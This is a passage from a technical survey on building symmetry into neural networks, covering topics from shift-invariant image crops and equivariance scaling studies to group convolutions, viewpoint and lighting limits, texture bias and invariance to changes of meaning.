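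For circular shifts, Shifman and Weiss let the crops wrap around the picture's edges. Every shifted picture then has the same set of crops, so the output cannot change. This gave DINOv2 100 percent consistency and 83.9 percent accuracy without retraining. A designer can therefore guarantee exact invariance to circular shifts in a network that has already learned most of what it needs from data.

### Data, computation and scale

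Many researchers expect built-in symmetry to lose its advantage with more training, since a flexible network can learn the symmetry from examples. Image classifiers are a poor test of this because their designs and training differ in many ways. Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues (2024), in *Does Equivariance Matter at Scale?*, made a cleaner comparison using simulated solid objects that fall and collide. The network had to predict an object's next position from its positions at the two moments before. Shifting, rotating or mirroring the whole scene should change the prediction in the same way.

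They compared an ordinary transformer with one that is equivariant to all these changes and otherwise as similar as possible. The training set had 400,000 simulations, and the computation for each network ranged from 10^16 to 10^19 arithmetic operations. Within this range, the equivariant transformer had about half the prediction error for the same amount of computation. For C operations, the fitted errors were

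1.03 / C^0.268 for the ordinary transformer and 0.14 / C^0.236 for the equivariant one.

By these formulas, the ordinary transformer's error was 2.3 times as large at the bottom of the range and 1.8 times as large at the top. The exponents are too uncertain to show that the gap is closing, and Brehmer and colleagues describe it as roughly constant.

With little data, the ordinary transformer did much worse than the equivariant network. Data augmentation made it equally accurate after thousands of passes through the small training set, each time with newly shifted and rotated copies. Augmentation made no difference when the training set was so large that the transformer used each example only once. Augmentation can therefore make up for missing data, but in this experiment it did not save computation.

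Comparing networks by number of operations favours the equivariant network, because its operations run less efficiently on current hardware. Two networks with the same count could differ tenfold in training time. Brehmer and colleagues also studied only one task, with a millionth of the computation used for the largest language models of the time.

*Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields* (Ngo and Ravanbakhsh, 2025) reports a larger advantage. A neural force field predicts the energy of a molecule and the force on each atom, which otherwise require slow quantum-mechanical calculations. Rotating the molecule should leave the energy unchanged and rotate the forces. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh trained four kinds of network on up to 34 million examples and fitted the error to a constant times C^−γ, where C is the amount of computation. A larger γ means that the error falls faster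 as computation grows.

| Network | How it treats rotations | γ | Fall in error with ten times the computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain message-passing network | No constraint | 0.142 | 28% |
| EGNN | Equivariant, using vectors | 0.173 | 33% |
| GemNet-OC | Uses distances and angles, which do not change | 0.255 | 44% |
| eSEN | Equivariant, using more detailed geometric quantities | 0.403 | 60% |

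Since γ differs, the gap widens with scale. The same pattern held when Ngo and Ravanbakhsh measured training time instead of operations. They also trained the plain network with an extra penalty for violating the symmetry, but this did not improve its γ, and the additional rotated copies required more computation. When the networks were trained on only 1 percent of the data for 100 passes, augmentation prevented the plain network from overfitting, but eSEN's lead still grew.

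The four networks differ in more than symmetry. GemNet-OC, for example, combines information from four atoms at a time. The best evidence that symmetry itself helps is that eSEN's γ rose when Ngo and Ravanbakhsh made its geometric quantities more detailed and left the design otherwise the same. But they excluded ordinary transformers, which were unstable in their larger runs, so the study lacks the strongest competitor without built-in symmetry.

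It also provides little evidence about shifts. The growing advantage concerns rotations, since even the plain network receives the positions of atoms relative to one another, which makes it shift-invariant by design.

### AlphaFold 3

Protein structure prediction went in the opposite direction. AlphaFold 2 had built-in equivariance and attached a frame of reference to each amino acid, the building block of proteins. *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3* (Abramson, Adler and colleagues, 2024) describes its successor, which has no built-in equivariance and works directly with the coordinates of atoms. AlphaFold 3 starts from random positions and removes the noise step by step. It learned from augmented training data to treat shifted and rotated copies of a molecule alike.

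According to *Comprehensive evaluation of artificial intelligence-empowered approaches for protein–aptamer complex prediction*, this change lets AlphaFold 3 handle molecules in general. Many drugs, for instance, have no amino acids to attach a frame to. *How the technologies behind self‐driving cars, social networks, ChatGPT, and DALL‐E2* (2024) remarks that the new structure module abandons almost everything researchers had credited for AlphaFold 2's success.

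AlphaFold 3 shows that a leading scientific system can do without built-in equivariance. Its way of generating structures and the range of molecules it covers changed at the same time, so it doesn't show whether removing equivariance improved the predictions. Brehmer and colleagues mention that AlphaFold 3's developers saw no benefit from equivariant designs, but a controlled comparison like the one Brehmer and colleagues ran would be stronger evidence. Several later systems for molecules and materials have also replaced built-in equivariance with data augmentation, which is simpler to program and often takes less compute to run.

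### Symmetries learned from a few altered copies

Augmentation may work well for AlphaFold 3 partly because shifts and rotations happen to be easy for transformers to learn. *How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?* describes experiments in which very small transformers, with about 51,000 adjustable numbers, learned to classify objects given as clouds of points in space. For each kind of transformation, the researchers varied the number of altered copies per training object. They found this order, from easiest to hardest:

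1. Shifts, rotations (with or without mirroring) and changes of size, each by itself.
2. Combinations of these, such as a shift together with a rotation.
3. Transformations that change angles, such as stretching and shearing.

The researchers also tested whether stretching was difficult only because a stretched chair may no longer look like a chair. They built a set of shapes that differ only in properties that stretching preserves, such as the number of holes or whether two rings are linked. The transformers still needed many more copies for stretching and shearing, and they remained less accurate.

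The difficulty of combinations is more puzzling. If a function f is exactly invariant to every shift T and every rotation R, then

f(TRx) = f(Rx) = f(x),

so invariance to both together costs nothing extra. Learned invariance is only approximate, however, and small errors can add up. Shifts and rotations in space also have three independent directions each, so a fixed number of copies covers their six-dimensional combination more thinly. The researchers offer these as likely explanations and have not tested them separately. Giving the transformers more attention heads, which work in parallel, did not help much.

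A second experiment went beyond the trained range. The objects were about two units wide.

| Transformation | Range in training | Range in the harder test |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation | 0 to 90 degrees | 90 to 180 degrees |
| Shift | 0 to 1.5 units | 1.5 to 3 units |
| Enlargement | 1 to 1.5 times | 1.5 to 2 times |

The transformers handled all three to some degree, so they had learned more than a list of familiar positions. Beyond the trained range, they did best on enlargements and worst on shifts, although shifts had been among the easiest transformations within it. DeepSets, a simpler network that processes each point separately and then adds up the results, performed close to chance on the larger shifts. In a similar test with molecules, performance on shifts was again worse than on rotations and enlargements, and it was the most sensitive to the number of altered copies.

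A designer can make a point-cloud network exactly shift-invariant, with almost no extra computation, by subtracting the average position from every point. No equally simple method works for rotations, because symmetrical objects lack a single standard orientation.

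## Which other changes to an image can be built in?

The construction for shifts also works for any change that follows a fixed rule on the pixels and can be undone. Rotations by 90 degrees meet both conditions exactly. Most other changes meet them only in part, usually because the original picture lacks some of the information needed to compute the changed one.

| Change | Can a program compute the changed picture from the original pixels alone? |
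|---|---|
| Quarter turn of the picture | Yes, exactly |
| Turn by another angle | Yes, with small errors between pixels |
| Change of size | Shrinking yes, but enlarging cannot restore lost detail |
| Change of lighting | Only if every pixel brightens or darkens by the same factor |
| Object turned in depth | No |
| New texture or drawing style | No, the program also needs a sample of the new texture |

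### Quarter turns

An ordinary convolution applies a filter at every position, but in only one orientation. Cohen and Welling (2016), in *Group Equivariant Convolutional Networks*, also apply rotated copies of the filter. For example, a filter of 2 by 2 weights might respond where brightness increases from left to right. The table gives its four copies, each a quarter turn anticlockwise from the one before, with the top row of weights before the slash. The example image patch is dark on the left and bright on the right, (0, 1 / 0, 1), and a quarter turn anticlockwise makes it (1, 1 / 0, 0).

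| Copy of the filter | Response to the patch | Response after the patch turns |
|---|---|---|
| (−1, 1 / −1, 1) | 2 | 0 |
| (1, 1 / −1, −1) | 0 | 2 |
| (1, −1 / 1, −1) | −2 | 0 |
| (−1, −1 / 1, 1) | 0 | −2 |

When the patch turns, the list of responses moves one place down and the last entry returns to the top, like a pattern on the ring of four. With negatives set to zero, the responses add up to 2 both times. In general, the response for a combination g of a turn and a shift is

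y(g) = Σ w(g⁻¹p) x(p), summed over all pixels p,

where g⁻¹p is the place that pixel p comes from when g is undone. For pure shifts, this is the ordinary convolution. Filters in later layers read all four orientations at once, so their rotated copies have to turn and also move one place along the list.

Cohen and Welling tested this on handwritten digits turned by random angles. An ordinary network misclassified 5.03 percent of 50,000 test digits. The network with quarter turns built in misclassified 2.28 percent, with half as many filters per layer to keep the number of weights about the same. A third version, which took the maximum over the four orientations after every layer, misclassified 3.21 percent. Taking the maximum this early discards how neighbouring strokes are oriented relative to each other, information that helps to tell digits apart.

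The method also helped on CIFAR-10, where most objects are upright. Building in quarter turns and mirror images reduced the error of a 44-layer network from 9.45 to 6.46 percent. When the training pictures were mirrored and slightly shifted, the error fell less, from 5.61 to 4.94 percent. Edges and corners occur at many angles even in upright objects, which may explain the gain.

### Is convolution the only way?

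For networks made of ordinary layers, it is. Kondor and Trivedi (2018), in *On the Generalization of Equivariance and Convolution in Neural Networks*, proved that such a network is equivariant to a group if and only if every layer is a convolution over that group, in a generalised sense. The ring shows why. A layer without any restriction computes

y[i] = Σ W[i, j] x[j], summed over all positions j,

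with a separate weight for every pair of positions. If shifting the input by s must shift the output by s, then W[i + s, j + s] has to equal W[i, j] for every s. The weight can therefore depend only on the distance j − i, and the layer is a convolution. On a ring of four, this leaves 4 free weights out of 16.

The theorem has several conditions:

- The group is compact, which includes all finite groups and the rotations of a circle or sphere. Shifts on an unlimited plane are not compact, but Kondor and Trivedi note that the analysis still works for them with small modifications.
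- Each layer is a linear map followed by a nonlinear function that acts on each unit separately.
- The group moves the units of a layer among themselves and can carry any unit to the place of any other.
- Every layer follows the change, not just the final output.

Methods outside these conditions can be equivariant without convolution. Adaptive sampling, for example, chooses which responses to keep based on the image, so it is not a fixed linear map. *Theoretical Aspects of Group Equivariant Neural Networks* (2020) states the result more narrowly, for linear maps between layers. Both versions of the theorem start from a known group acting on the input, and neither helps to find one.

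### Turns by any angle

A turn of 30 degrees moves most pixels to places between grid points, so a program has to estimate the new values from their neighbours. A separate copy of the filter for every angle would also be impractical. Steerable filters solve the second problem, because every rotated copy is a weighted sum of a few fixed filters. The simplest pair measures how fast brightness increases to the right, a, and upwards, b. The increase in direction θ is then

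a cos θ + b sin θ.

If a is 3 and b is 4, the increase is greatest at about 53 degrees, where it equals 5. After the picture turns by 30 degrees, the greatest increase is still 5, but at about 83 degrees. The strength of the edge is therefore invariant, and its direction is equivariant because it turns with the picture.

The nonlinear function can spoil this. A quarter turn changes (3, 4) into (−4, 3), and setting negatives to zero leaves (0, 3), whose length is 3 instead of 5. One solution is to apply the function to the length only. Another is to compute the responses at a set of evenly spaced angles, as in the quarter-turn network. *General E(2)-Equivariant Steerable CNNs* (2019) compares different numbers of angles:

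| Angles built in | Error on rotated digits (%) | Error on upright digits (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.48 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 1.32 | 0.87 |
| 4 | 1.02 | 0.99 |
| 8 | 0.84 | 0.89 |
| 12 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| 16 | 0.82 | 0.95 |

On rotated digits, most of the gain came from the first four angles, and using more than twelve brought no further gain. On upright digits, the extra angles made results slightly worse, probably because rotation can turn a 6 into a 9, which changes the right answer. A network that pools over all angles can tell the two apart only by small differences in how people write them. If the distinction matters, the designer can keep the layers equivariant and leave out the final pooling over angles, so that the classifier still receives the orientation.

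### Changes of size

A program that halves the length of a row of pixels by averaging neighbouring pairs turns both (5, 1, 3, 3) and (3, 3, 3, 3) into (3, 3), so the original row can't be recovered from the result. Because shrinking steps can be combined but not undone, they form a semigroup rather than a group.

This is enough for a weaker construction. *Deep Scale-spaces* (2019) extends group convolution to shrinking alone, using a stack of increasingly blurred copies of the picture. Two blurs in a row are equivalent to one stronger blur, so the levels of the stack combine in the same way as shrinking steps. When an object shrinks, its response moves to another level, and pooling over levels removes the difference. But a real stack has only a few levels, so a response can move past the last one, just as a shifted object can leave the frame.

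### Lighting

If a longer exposure doubles every pixel value, dividing by the average brightness removes the change. The effect of moving a lamp is harder to remove, because the change in each pixel depends on the shape of the surface. A matte surface looks brightest where it faces the lamp, so a dark patch may be dark paint or a surface tilted away from the light.

Take one photograph with a lamp beside the camera and another with an equally strong lamp directly to one side. If a spot has reflectance r and tilts towards the side lamp by an angle t, its brightness is

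J = r cos t in the first picture and I = r sin t in the second.

For any two brightness values, these equations have a solution: tan t = I/J and r² = I² + J². If both values are 0.5, the tilt is 45 degrees and the reflectance about 0.71. Following the slopes along each row of pixels then gives a complete surface. A single, strangely painted object could therefore look like a face under one lamp and a car under the other.

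*In Search of Illumination Invariants*, by Chen, Belhumeur and Jacobs, proves that any two smooth pictures without completely black areas could show the same matte object under different distant lamps. A function that ignores lighting on all such objects must therefore give every such picture the same value, so it cannot recognise anything.

Objects that look like a face under one lamp and a car under another are very rare, and a recogniser can use that. Chen and colleagues analysed more than 20 million measurements from 1,280 photographs of 20 objects and found that the direction in which brightness changes at a point is fairly insensitive to the direction of the light. This is a statistical regularity of common objects, so it may not hold for a new one.

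### Objects turned in depth

A mug with its handle at the back can look exactly like a cup without a handle. After half a turn, only the mug's picture shows a handle. No rule can compute the turned picture from the original pixels, because it would have to give two different results for the same input. Howell, Klee and colleagues (2023) explain in *Equivariant Single View Pose Prediction Via Induced and Restricted Representations* that rotations in space form a group but have no natural action on a flat picture.

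The loss of depth causes trouble even when nothing is hidden. In 1992, Moses and Ullman, in *Limitations of Non Model-Based Recognition Schemes*, studied objects made of separate points in space. They proved that a function which gives the same value for every view of every such object must be constant. The proof changes one object into another, point by point. For three points, the steps are

(a₁, a₂, a₃), (b₁, a₂, a₃), (b₁, b₂, a₃), (b₁, b₂, b₃).

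The first two objects differ only in one point, which is a₁ in one and b₁ in the other. Seen along the line from a₁ to b₁, these points fall on the same spot, so the objects look identical. An invariant function gives both objects the same value for this view, and therefore for all their views. Repeating the argument for each successive pair shows that the function also gives the first and last objects the same value, whatever they are.

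Moses and Ullman showed that the function must still be constant even if it is allowed to fail on up to about 14 percent of viewing directions, provided that it fails from similar directions for similar objects.

Viewpoint invariants do exist for some restricted classes of objects. An idealised face, for example, is mirror-symmetric, so the ratio of the distance between the eyes to the distance between the corners of the mouth stays the same when the head turns, under the simplified projection used in the proof. *Extracting Projective Structure from Single Perspective Views of 3D Point Sets* derives similar invariants for the corners of polyhedra. But a general recogniser needs information about the particular objects it will be used on, which a network can get from training.

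Some designs combine learning with a built-in symmetry. *Image to Icosahedral Projection for SO(3) Object Reasoning from Single-View Images* (Klee, Biza and colleagues, 2022) describes a network that learns to project a picture onto an icosahedron, a solid with twenty faces, and then applies a group convolution over the rotations of that solid. The convolution is exactly equivariant, but the learned projection makes the whole network only approximately equivariant.

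### Tests with unusual poses

Image classifiers of the 2010s were poor at recognising objects from unfamiliar angles. *Strike (with) a Pose* (Alcorn, Li and colleagues, 2018) rendered 30 detailed computer models of vehicles and street objects in random positions and orientations. For the median object, the Inception-v3 network was correct in only 3.09 percent of poses. Rotating an object by 8 to 10 degrees could be enough to turn a correct answer into a wrong one. The network recognised 83 percent of ordinary views, so the rendering was not the main problem. But the random poses also varied in distance, so the 3.09 percent figure does not measure the effect of rotation alone.

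Alcorn and colleagues also trained a network on the poses that had caused errors, but this helped little with other objects of the same category. Ordinary data augmentation also cannot show the sides of an object that are hidden in the original image.

Larger collections of photographs contain more viewpoints. *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses* (2022) found that networks trained on hundreds of millions or billions of pictures were quite robust. One, a version of EfficientNet, failed on only 14.5 percent of random poses.

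In *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024) used that EfficientNet to choose harder pictures. They rendered 51 objects upright and in a rotated pose that the network recognised. For most objects, they also rendered a rotated pose that it did not recognise. People and other models then chose between two names for each picture, so guessing would be right 50 percent of the time.

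| Viewer | Upright (%) | Unusual poses (%) |
|---|---|---|
| People, unlimited time | 98.0 | 98.9 |
| People, 40 milliseconds | 90.2 | 69.8 |
| Five image classifiers, average | 99.6 | 67.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.1 | 62.5 |
| GPT-4o | 100 | 84.8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100 | 97.7 |

Pictures chosen because they fool one network are likely to be harder for similar networks too. On the poses that EfficientNet had recognised, the five classifiers averaged 80 percent, still well below people. Gemini, a 2024 model, named objects in these poses almost as well as people with unlimited time, but nobody outside Google knows whether its design or its training data made the difference.

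Bonnen, Malik and Kanazawa (2026) tested learning from many viewpoints more directly in *Human-level 3D shape perception emerges from multi-view learning*. They studied VGGT, a transformer with no built-in rules of geometry that learned to predict depth and camera positions from several pictures of the same scene. In the test, two pictures showed one object from different angles and a third showed another object. VGGT processed the pictures in pairs, and the researchers took the picture with the least confident depth estimates as the odd one out.

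On a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is a perfect score, VGGT scored 83.0 and people scored 78.9, a difference that could be due to chance. DINOv2, which supplies VGGT's image features but was trained on unrelated single pictures, scored 28.5. Training on several views of the same scene can therefore make a model highly tolerant of changes in viewpoint. However, the task involves comparing pictures, not naming an object seen once.

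The accuracy of image encoders without such training still depends on the viewing angle. *Evaluating Foundation Models' 3D Understanding Through Multi-View Correspondence Analysis* (2025) tested whether these encoders could mark out objects in views far from the reference pictures. Accuracy fell as the viewpoints grew further apart, and for two encoders it dropped sharply in the most extreme views.

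Recognising an object despite a rotation is also different from estimating how far it has turned. In *Rotated, but How Far?*, Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) tested twelve vision-language models on pairs of photographs of objects on a turntable. GPT-5.4, the best overall, was correct 98 percent of the time about whether an object had turned, and 53 percent of the time when classifying the turn as small, medium or large. People classified the turn correctly 89 percent of the time, and guessing would be correct 33 percent of the time.

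When asked for the exact angle, three of the models answered 0, 90 or 180 degrees at least 92 percent of the time, although six of the nine possible angles were other values. The models' internal responses did contain some information about the angle, because a simple read-out trained on them estimated the rough size of the turn better than the models' own answers did.

### Capsule networks

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, objected to pooling because a network that discards the exact positions of parts may classify an image as a face even if the mouth is above the nose. He wanted networks to keep each part's pose (its position, orientation and size) and use it to check whether the parts fit together.

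Capsule networks, which Sabour, Frosst and Hinton made widely known in 2017, do this with small groups of units called capsules. Each capsule outputs a list of numbers that describes whether a part is present and what its pose is. The network then uses each part's pose to predict the pose of the whole. Suppose a face has its centre at the nose and its mouth 20 pixels below. A nose at height 50 gives a predicted face centre of 50, and so does a mouth at height 30. If the mouth is at 70 instead, it gives a predicted centre of 90, which doesn't match the prediction from the nose. When a normal face moves up by ten pixels, both predictions become 60 and still match.

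The routing-by-agreement algorithm strengthens the connections from parts to a whole when the parts' predictions match. In principle, this should assign each part to one whole, producing a tree of parts and wholes for each picture. Cohen and Welling's group convolutions also detect parts in a fixed relation to each other, but only for transformations the designer has listed. Capsules learn how parts relate to wholes, but they must first learn to estimate each part's pose from pixels.

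*Why Capsule Neural Networks Do Not Scale* (2023) reports that capsule networks had not worked well beyond small sets of pictures. Earlier experiments by Paik, Kwak and Kim had found that extra layers did not improve accuracy and that the routing algorithms, the central part of the design, did not improve classification. The 2023 paper attributes these failures to the fact that the tree did not emerge in the trained networks. Hinton's objection to pooling may still be right, since these results concern only one way of answering it.

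### Texture and drawing style

A cat is still a cat in a pencil drawing, but no fixed operation on pixels turns photographs into drawings and back. Style transfer programs, which make such pictures, rely on trained networks and need an example of the new style. Once a program has replaced the texture of the cat's fur, the original texture is lost.

Geirhos and colleagues used style transfer in 2018 to find out which cue matters more to a classifier. They combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, for instance an airplane with the texture of clocks. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) gives their measure of shape bias as

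shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers).

If a network labels 15 of 100 such pictures "airplane", 45 "clock" and 40 something else, its shape bias is 15/60, or 25 percent, because the measure ignores the last 40. People mostly chose the shape, whereas a standard ResNet-50 classified by texture in 70 to 80 percent of trials, according to *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025).

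Later work found problems with the pictures. The texture covered the background as well as the object, which gave texture an advantage over shape. *Visual Anagrams* reports that removing the texture from the background raised the shape bias of ordinary networks about as much as training on restyled pictures did. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) found that people often disagreed about which texture a picture showed. Their agreement was 0.29 for texture and 0.73 for shape, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. With newly designed pictures, agreement rose to 0.80 for texture and 0.98 for shape.

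In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) removed one cue at a time instead of setting two against each other. They smoothed away texture, or cut the picture into a grid and shuffled the pieces. Shuffling a 3-by-3 grid destroys the overall shape, and shuffling a 6-by-6 grid also breaks up smaller parts. The table shows how much of its original accuracy, as a share, a ResNet50 with basic training kept after each change.

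| Change to the picture | Accuracy kept (%) |
|---|---|
| Texture smoothed | 80 |
| Pieces of a 3-by-3 grid shuffled | 83 |
| Pieces of a 6-by-6 grid shuffled | 28 |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that the network depends mainly on local shape, such as the outline of an ear or a wheel. By their own measure, their smoothing left about half of the texture, so the 80 percent may understate how much texture matters. The result for small pieces is clearer. People kept 76 percent of their accuracy on that test, and the same ResNet50 design kept 62 percent after more modern training. Much of the network's weakness therefore came from its training rather than from convolution.

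The cue that networks relied on most also varied with the subject. Networks for satellite images relied more on texture, and networks for medical images more on colour. Making a network ignore texture would probably help it recognise drawings of cats but make it worse at telling a wheat field from a meadow.

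## Why is invariance to changes of meaning or relation hard to build?

A designer can write down the rule for shifting an image before training begins, but nobody has a comparable rule for replacing every circle in a picture with a star, or for rewording a sentence without changing its meaning. Applying such a rule would require finding the circles or understanding the sentence, which is what the network was meant to learn.

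### What the construction needs

Pitts and McCulloch made a measurement invariant by averaging it over all transformed versions of the input. The same method works for any network. *Universal Invariant and Equivariant Graph Neural Networks* (2019) describes the case of a finite group as trivial: take a network design that can approximate any function, and average it over the group. The method depends on four conditions:

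1. The designer can write each change down before training, as an operation on the raw input.
2. The changes form a group, which means that they combine and undo each other within the set.
3. No change in the set alters the right answer.
4. A computer can calculate the sum over all the changes.

Averaging a measurement over a set of changes can fail to make it invariant if the set has no way to undo one of the changes. Suppose that a measurement f gives 4 for "a large dog" and 2 for "a big dog", and that the set has two members, doing nothing and replacing "large" with "big". The average for "a large dog" is (4 + 2)/2 = 3, but the average for "a big dog" is (2 + 2)/2 = 2, because there is no "large" to replace. If the second member instead swaps the two words, it undoes itself and both averages are 3.

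If a change alters the right answer, a network built to be invariant to that change will get either the original or the changed input wrong, because it has to give both the same output, and training cannot correct this.

The sum is easy to compute for shifts, because one run of a convolutional network with global pooling covers all of them. Other sets of changes are much larger. Ten objects can be arranged in 3,628,800 ways, and a text with 20 words that each have three interchangeable forms has about 3.5 billion versions. *Equivariance via Minimal Frame Averaging for More Symmetries and Efficiency* (2024) notes that the full average quickly becomes impossible to compute as the group grows.

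A designer can often avoid this last problem. *Frame Averaging for Invariant and Equivariant Network Design* (2021) replaces the whole group with a small subset, called a frame, that depends on the input and changes with it. Suppose a camera adds the same amount to every pixel. The amount can be any number, so the group is infinite, but the frame needs only one member, the mean brightness, which the program subtracts. The row (5, 1, 3, 3) has a mean of 3 and the brighter row (15, 11, 13, 13) has a mean of 13, so both become (2, −2, 0, 0).

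### From shifts to stories

The table applies the conditions to five kinds of change.

| Change | Rule on the raw input | Can another change undo it? | Right answer | Sum over all versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shifting a picture | Move every pixel equally | Yes, if the edges join | Same for "Is there a cat?" | One run of a network |
| Exchanging synonyms | A word list, but the choice depends on the sentence | Yes, if words trade places | Usually the same | Billions of versions |
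| Paraphrasing | None known | Often not | Same only if no needed detail is lost | No complete list |
| Swapping each object for another | Simple for a list of objects, unknown for pixels | Yes, for a list | Same for "Do they match?" | Millions for ten objects |
| Moving a story to a new setting | None known | Often not | Often different | No complete list |

Synonyms come closest to meeting the conditions, but "large" can replace "big" in "a big dog" and not in "my big sister", where "big" means older. Near-synonyms also cause problems when changes are combined. If "warm" may become "hot" and "hot" may become "scalding", then the set of allowed changes must also include "warm" to "scalding", even though a warm bath can be safe for a baby and a scalding one is not.

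A paraphrase can also drop information. "The dog bit the postman on Monday" and "The postman got a dog bite" may count as the same news, but no rule can recover the day from the second sentence.

Moving a story to a new setting requires knowledge of the world, because the writer has to know which facts the plot depends on before changing any of them. For example, a woman misses her train and phones her brother to say she will be late. In ancient Rome she might miss a ship and send a messenger, but then whether her brother knows by evening depends on how far the messenger has to travel.

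### Ten symbols and two orbits

Swapping objects meets all four conditions if the input is a list of symbols. Suppose that there are ten symbols and that the task is to label an ordered pair "same" or "different". There are 100 such pairs. A renaming π, which permutes the ten symbols, acts on both members at once:

(a, b) → (π(a), π(b)).

Renaming can turn (3, 3) into any other pair of equal symbols, and (3, 7) into any other pair of unequal ones. It can't turn (3, 3) into (3, 7), because π gives both 3s the same new name. The 100 pairs therefore form two orbits, one with the 10 "same" pairs and one with the 90 "different" pairs. An invariant learner needs only one labelled example from each orbit to label the other 98 pairs. For a learner without the symmetry, the same two examples leave 2^98 ways to label the rest.

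Tarski (1986), in *What are Logical Notions?*, reached the same count from philosophy. He proposed to call a notion logical if every one-to-one rearrangement of all the objects in the world leaves it unchanged. Only four relations between two objects qualify: the one that always holds, the one that never holds, identity and difference. nLab's *logicality and invariance* explains that an invariant relation is a union of orbits, and two orbits can form four unions.

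The 1,000 triples of symbols form five orbits. All three symbols are equal in one orbit (10 triples), exactly two are equal in three orbits (90 triples each), and all three differ in the last (720 triples). The orbit counts, 2 for pairs and 5 for triples, are Bell numbers, which count the ways to divide a set into groups. *Invariant and Equivariant Graph Networks* (2018) proves that they also give the number of free weights in an invariant linear layer. For a table with one entry per pair, such a layer has two weights instead of 100, one for the entries where the symbols match and one for all the others.

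The group must apply the same renaming to both members of a pair. If each member could be renamed independently, some renaming would turn (3, 3) into (3, 7). All 100 pairs would then form a single orbit, and an invariant network could not tell "same" from "different."

Tupper and Shahriari (2016), in *Which Learning Algorithms Can Generalize Identity-Based Rules to Novel Inputs?*, prove that many ordinary learners have this unwanted symmetry for letters they have never met. In their example, valid words consist of two identical letters, such as AA or CC, and no training word has Y or Z as its second letter. Let σ exchange Y and Z in second place only, so that it turns YY into YZ. Write L(D, w) for the rating that a learner gives to the word w after training on the data D. Two facts lead to the result:

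- σ does not affect the training data, so σ(D) = D.
- The learner has no prior preference among letters, so changing the training data and the test word in the same way leaves the rating as it was: L(σ(D), σ(w)) = L(D, w).

Together they give

L(D, YY) = L(σ(D), YZ) = L(D, YZ).

The learner must rate YY and YZ alike, however many layers it has. For networks that start from random weights, the result holds on average over many training runs. Tupper and Shahriari confirmed this with small networks. They argue informally that a learner can rate the two differently only if it checks whether the letters are identical or processes both positions in the same way.

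The proof also depends on each letter having its own input unit. *Generalizing Outside the Training Set* (2020) shows that a learner can partly extend the rule when letters share units. A fair test of whether a network has learned sameness must use symbols that were absent from its training, and *When can transformers reason with abstract symbols?* (2023) defines a family of such tests.

### Circles and stars

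A program can replace 3 with 7 in a list of symbols by looking up one entry, but to replace an object in a picture, it first has to identify the object's pixels. A shift copies each pixel to its new place regardless of what the picture shows, whereas which pixels change when a star replaces a circle depends on the picture.

A designer could try a fixed rule, such as replacing one particular 9-by-9-pixel pattern of a circle with another pattern. The rule would miss a circle that is one pixel wider, has a thicker outline or lies half behind a square. To cover every circle, the rule would need a detector that recognises circles regardless of size, colour and position. A designer with such a detector would already have most of the object representation that the invariance was meant to provide.

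Higgins, Amos and colleagues (2018), in *Towards a Definition of Disentangled Representations*, make the gap between objects and pixels explicit. They write w for the state of the world, b for the process that turns it into a picture, and h for the network that turns the picture into an internal representation. The whole path is f(w) = h(b(w)). A change g acts on the world, and the representation should follow it:

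g · f(w) = f(g · w).

In their example, one object sits on a grid whose opposite edges join. The object can move horizontally, move vertically or step through a repeating cycle of colours. They call a representation disentangled if it splits into separate parts and each kind of change affects only one part. A later task that doesn't depend on colour can then use only the other parts.

The definition gives no method for finding such a representation, and Higgins and colleagues point out that a suitable action on the representation may not exist. Two different scenes can produce the same picture, like the mug with its handle hidden and the cup without one. They then share a representation, and no operation on it can be right for both scenes. Higgins and colleagues suggest that a viewer can solve this problem by moving to look behind things.

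Knowing the group is also not enough to determine which parts a network should separate. The grid world's changes could be split into "move right", "move up" and "next colour", but "move right" could also be replaced with a combined step that moves the object right and gives it the next colour. This set reaches every state too, because the combined step followed by a backwards colour step is a plain move right. Higgins and colleagues regard the division into position and colour as natural, but leave how to find it to future work. They expect a system could discover it by acting on the world and observing what stays the same.

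*Symmetry-Based Representations for Artificial and Biological General Intelligence* (2022) still defines the changes on hypothetical abstract states, but the network receives only pictures, in which identity, size and position are mixed together. *Quantifying and Learning Linear Symmetry-Based Disentanglement* (2020) instead defines the changes directly on the data, which is more practical but again requires an operation that works on pixels.

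A designer can train a detector to find the objects and then treat its output as a list of symbols. The symmetry is exact from that point on, but the result is only as reliable as the detector. If the detector identifies each object correctly 98 percent of the time, and its errors are independent, it gets every object right in only 90 percent of five-object scenes.

### Ignoring too much

A network that is invariant to more changes can also distinguish fewer things. Tarski illustrates the general principle with geometry, following the nineteenth-century mathematician Felix Klein, who classified geometries by the transformations that leave the properties they study unchanged.

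| Transformations to ignore | A difference that survives | A difference that disappears |
|---|---|---|
| Moving, turning, mirroring and resizing | A right-angled triangle and an equilateral one | A centimetre and a metre |
| Also stretching and shearing | A triangle and a quadrilateral | Any two triangles |
| Also bending, without tearing | One triangle and two separate triangles | A triangle and a circle |
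| Every one-to-one rearrangement of points | A set of two points and a set of three | One connected figure and several pieces |

A network invariant to every exchange of one object for another could still count the objects and detect whether two of them match, but it could not distinguish a cup from a plate.

Trained networks can also ignore too much without any such design. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2018) describes two opposite errors. A network is too sensitive if its output changes when the right answer does not, as with the one-pixel shifts, and too invariant if its output stays the same when the right answer changes.

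To find errors of excessive invariance, Jacobsen and colleagues built an image classifier that loses no information, so it can run backwards from output to picture. The network turns a picture into a list with as many numbers as the picture has pixel values. The first thousand are its scores for the ImageNet categories, and the rest do not affect the label. They combined the scores from one picture with the remaining numbers from another and ran the network backwards. The new picture looked like the second one, but the network gave it exactly the same probabilities as the first for all thousand categories.

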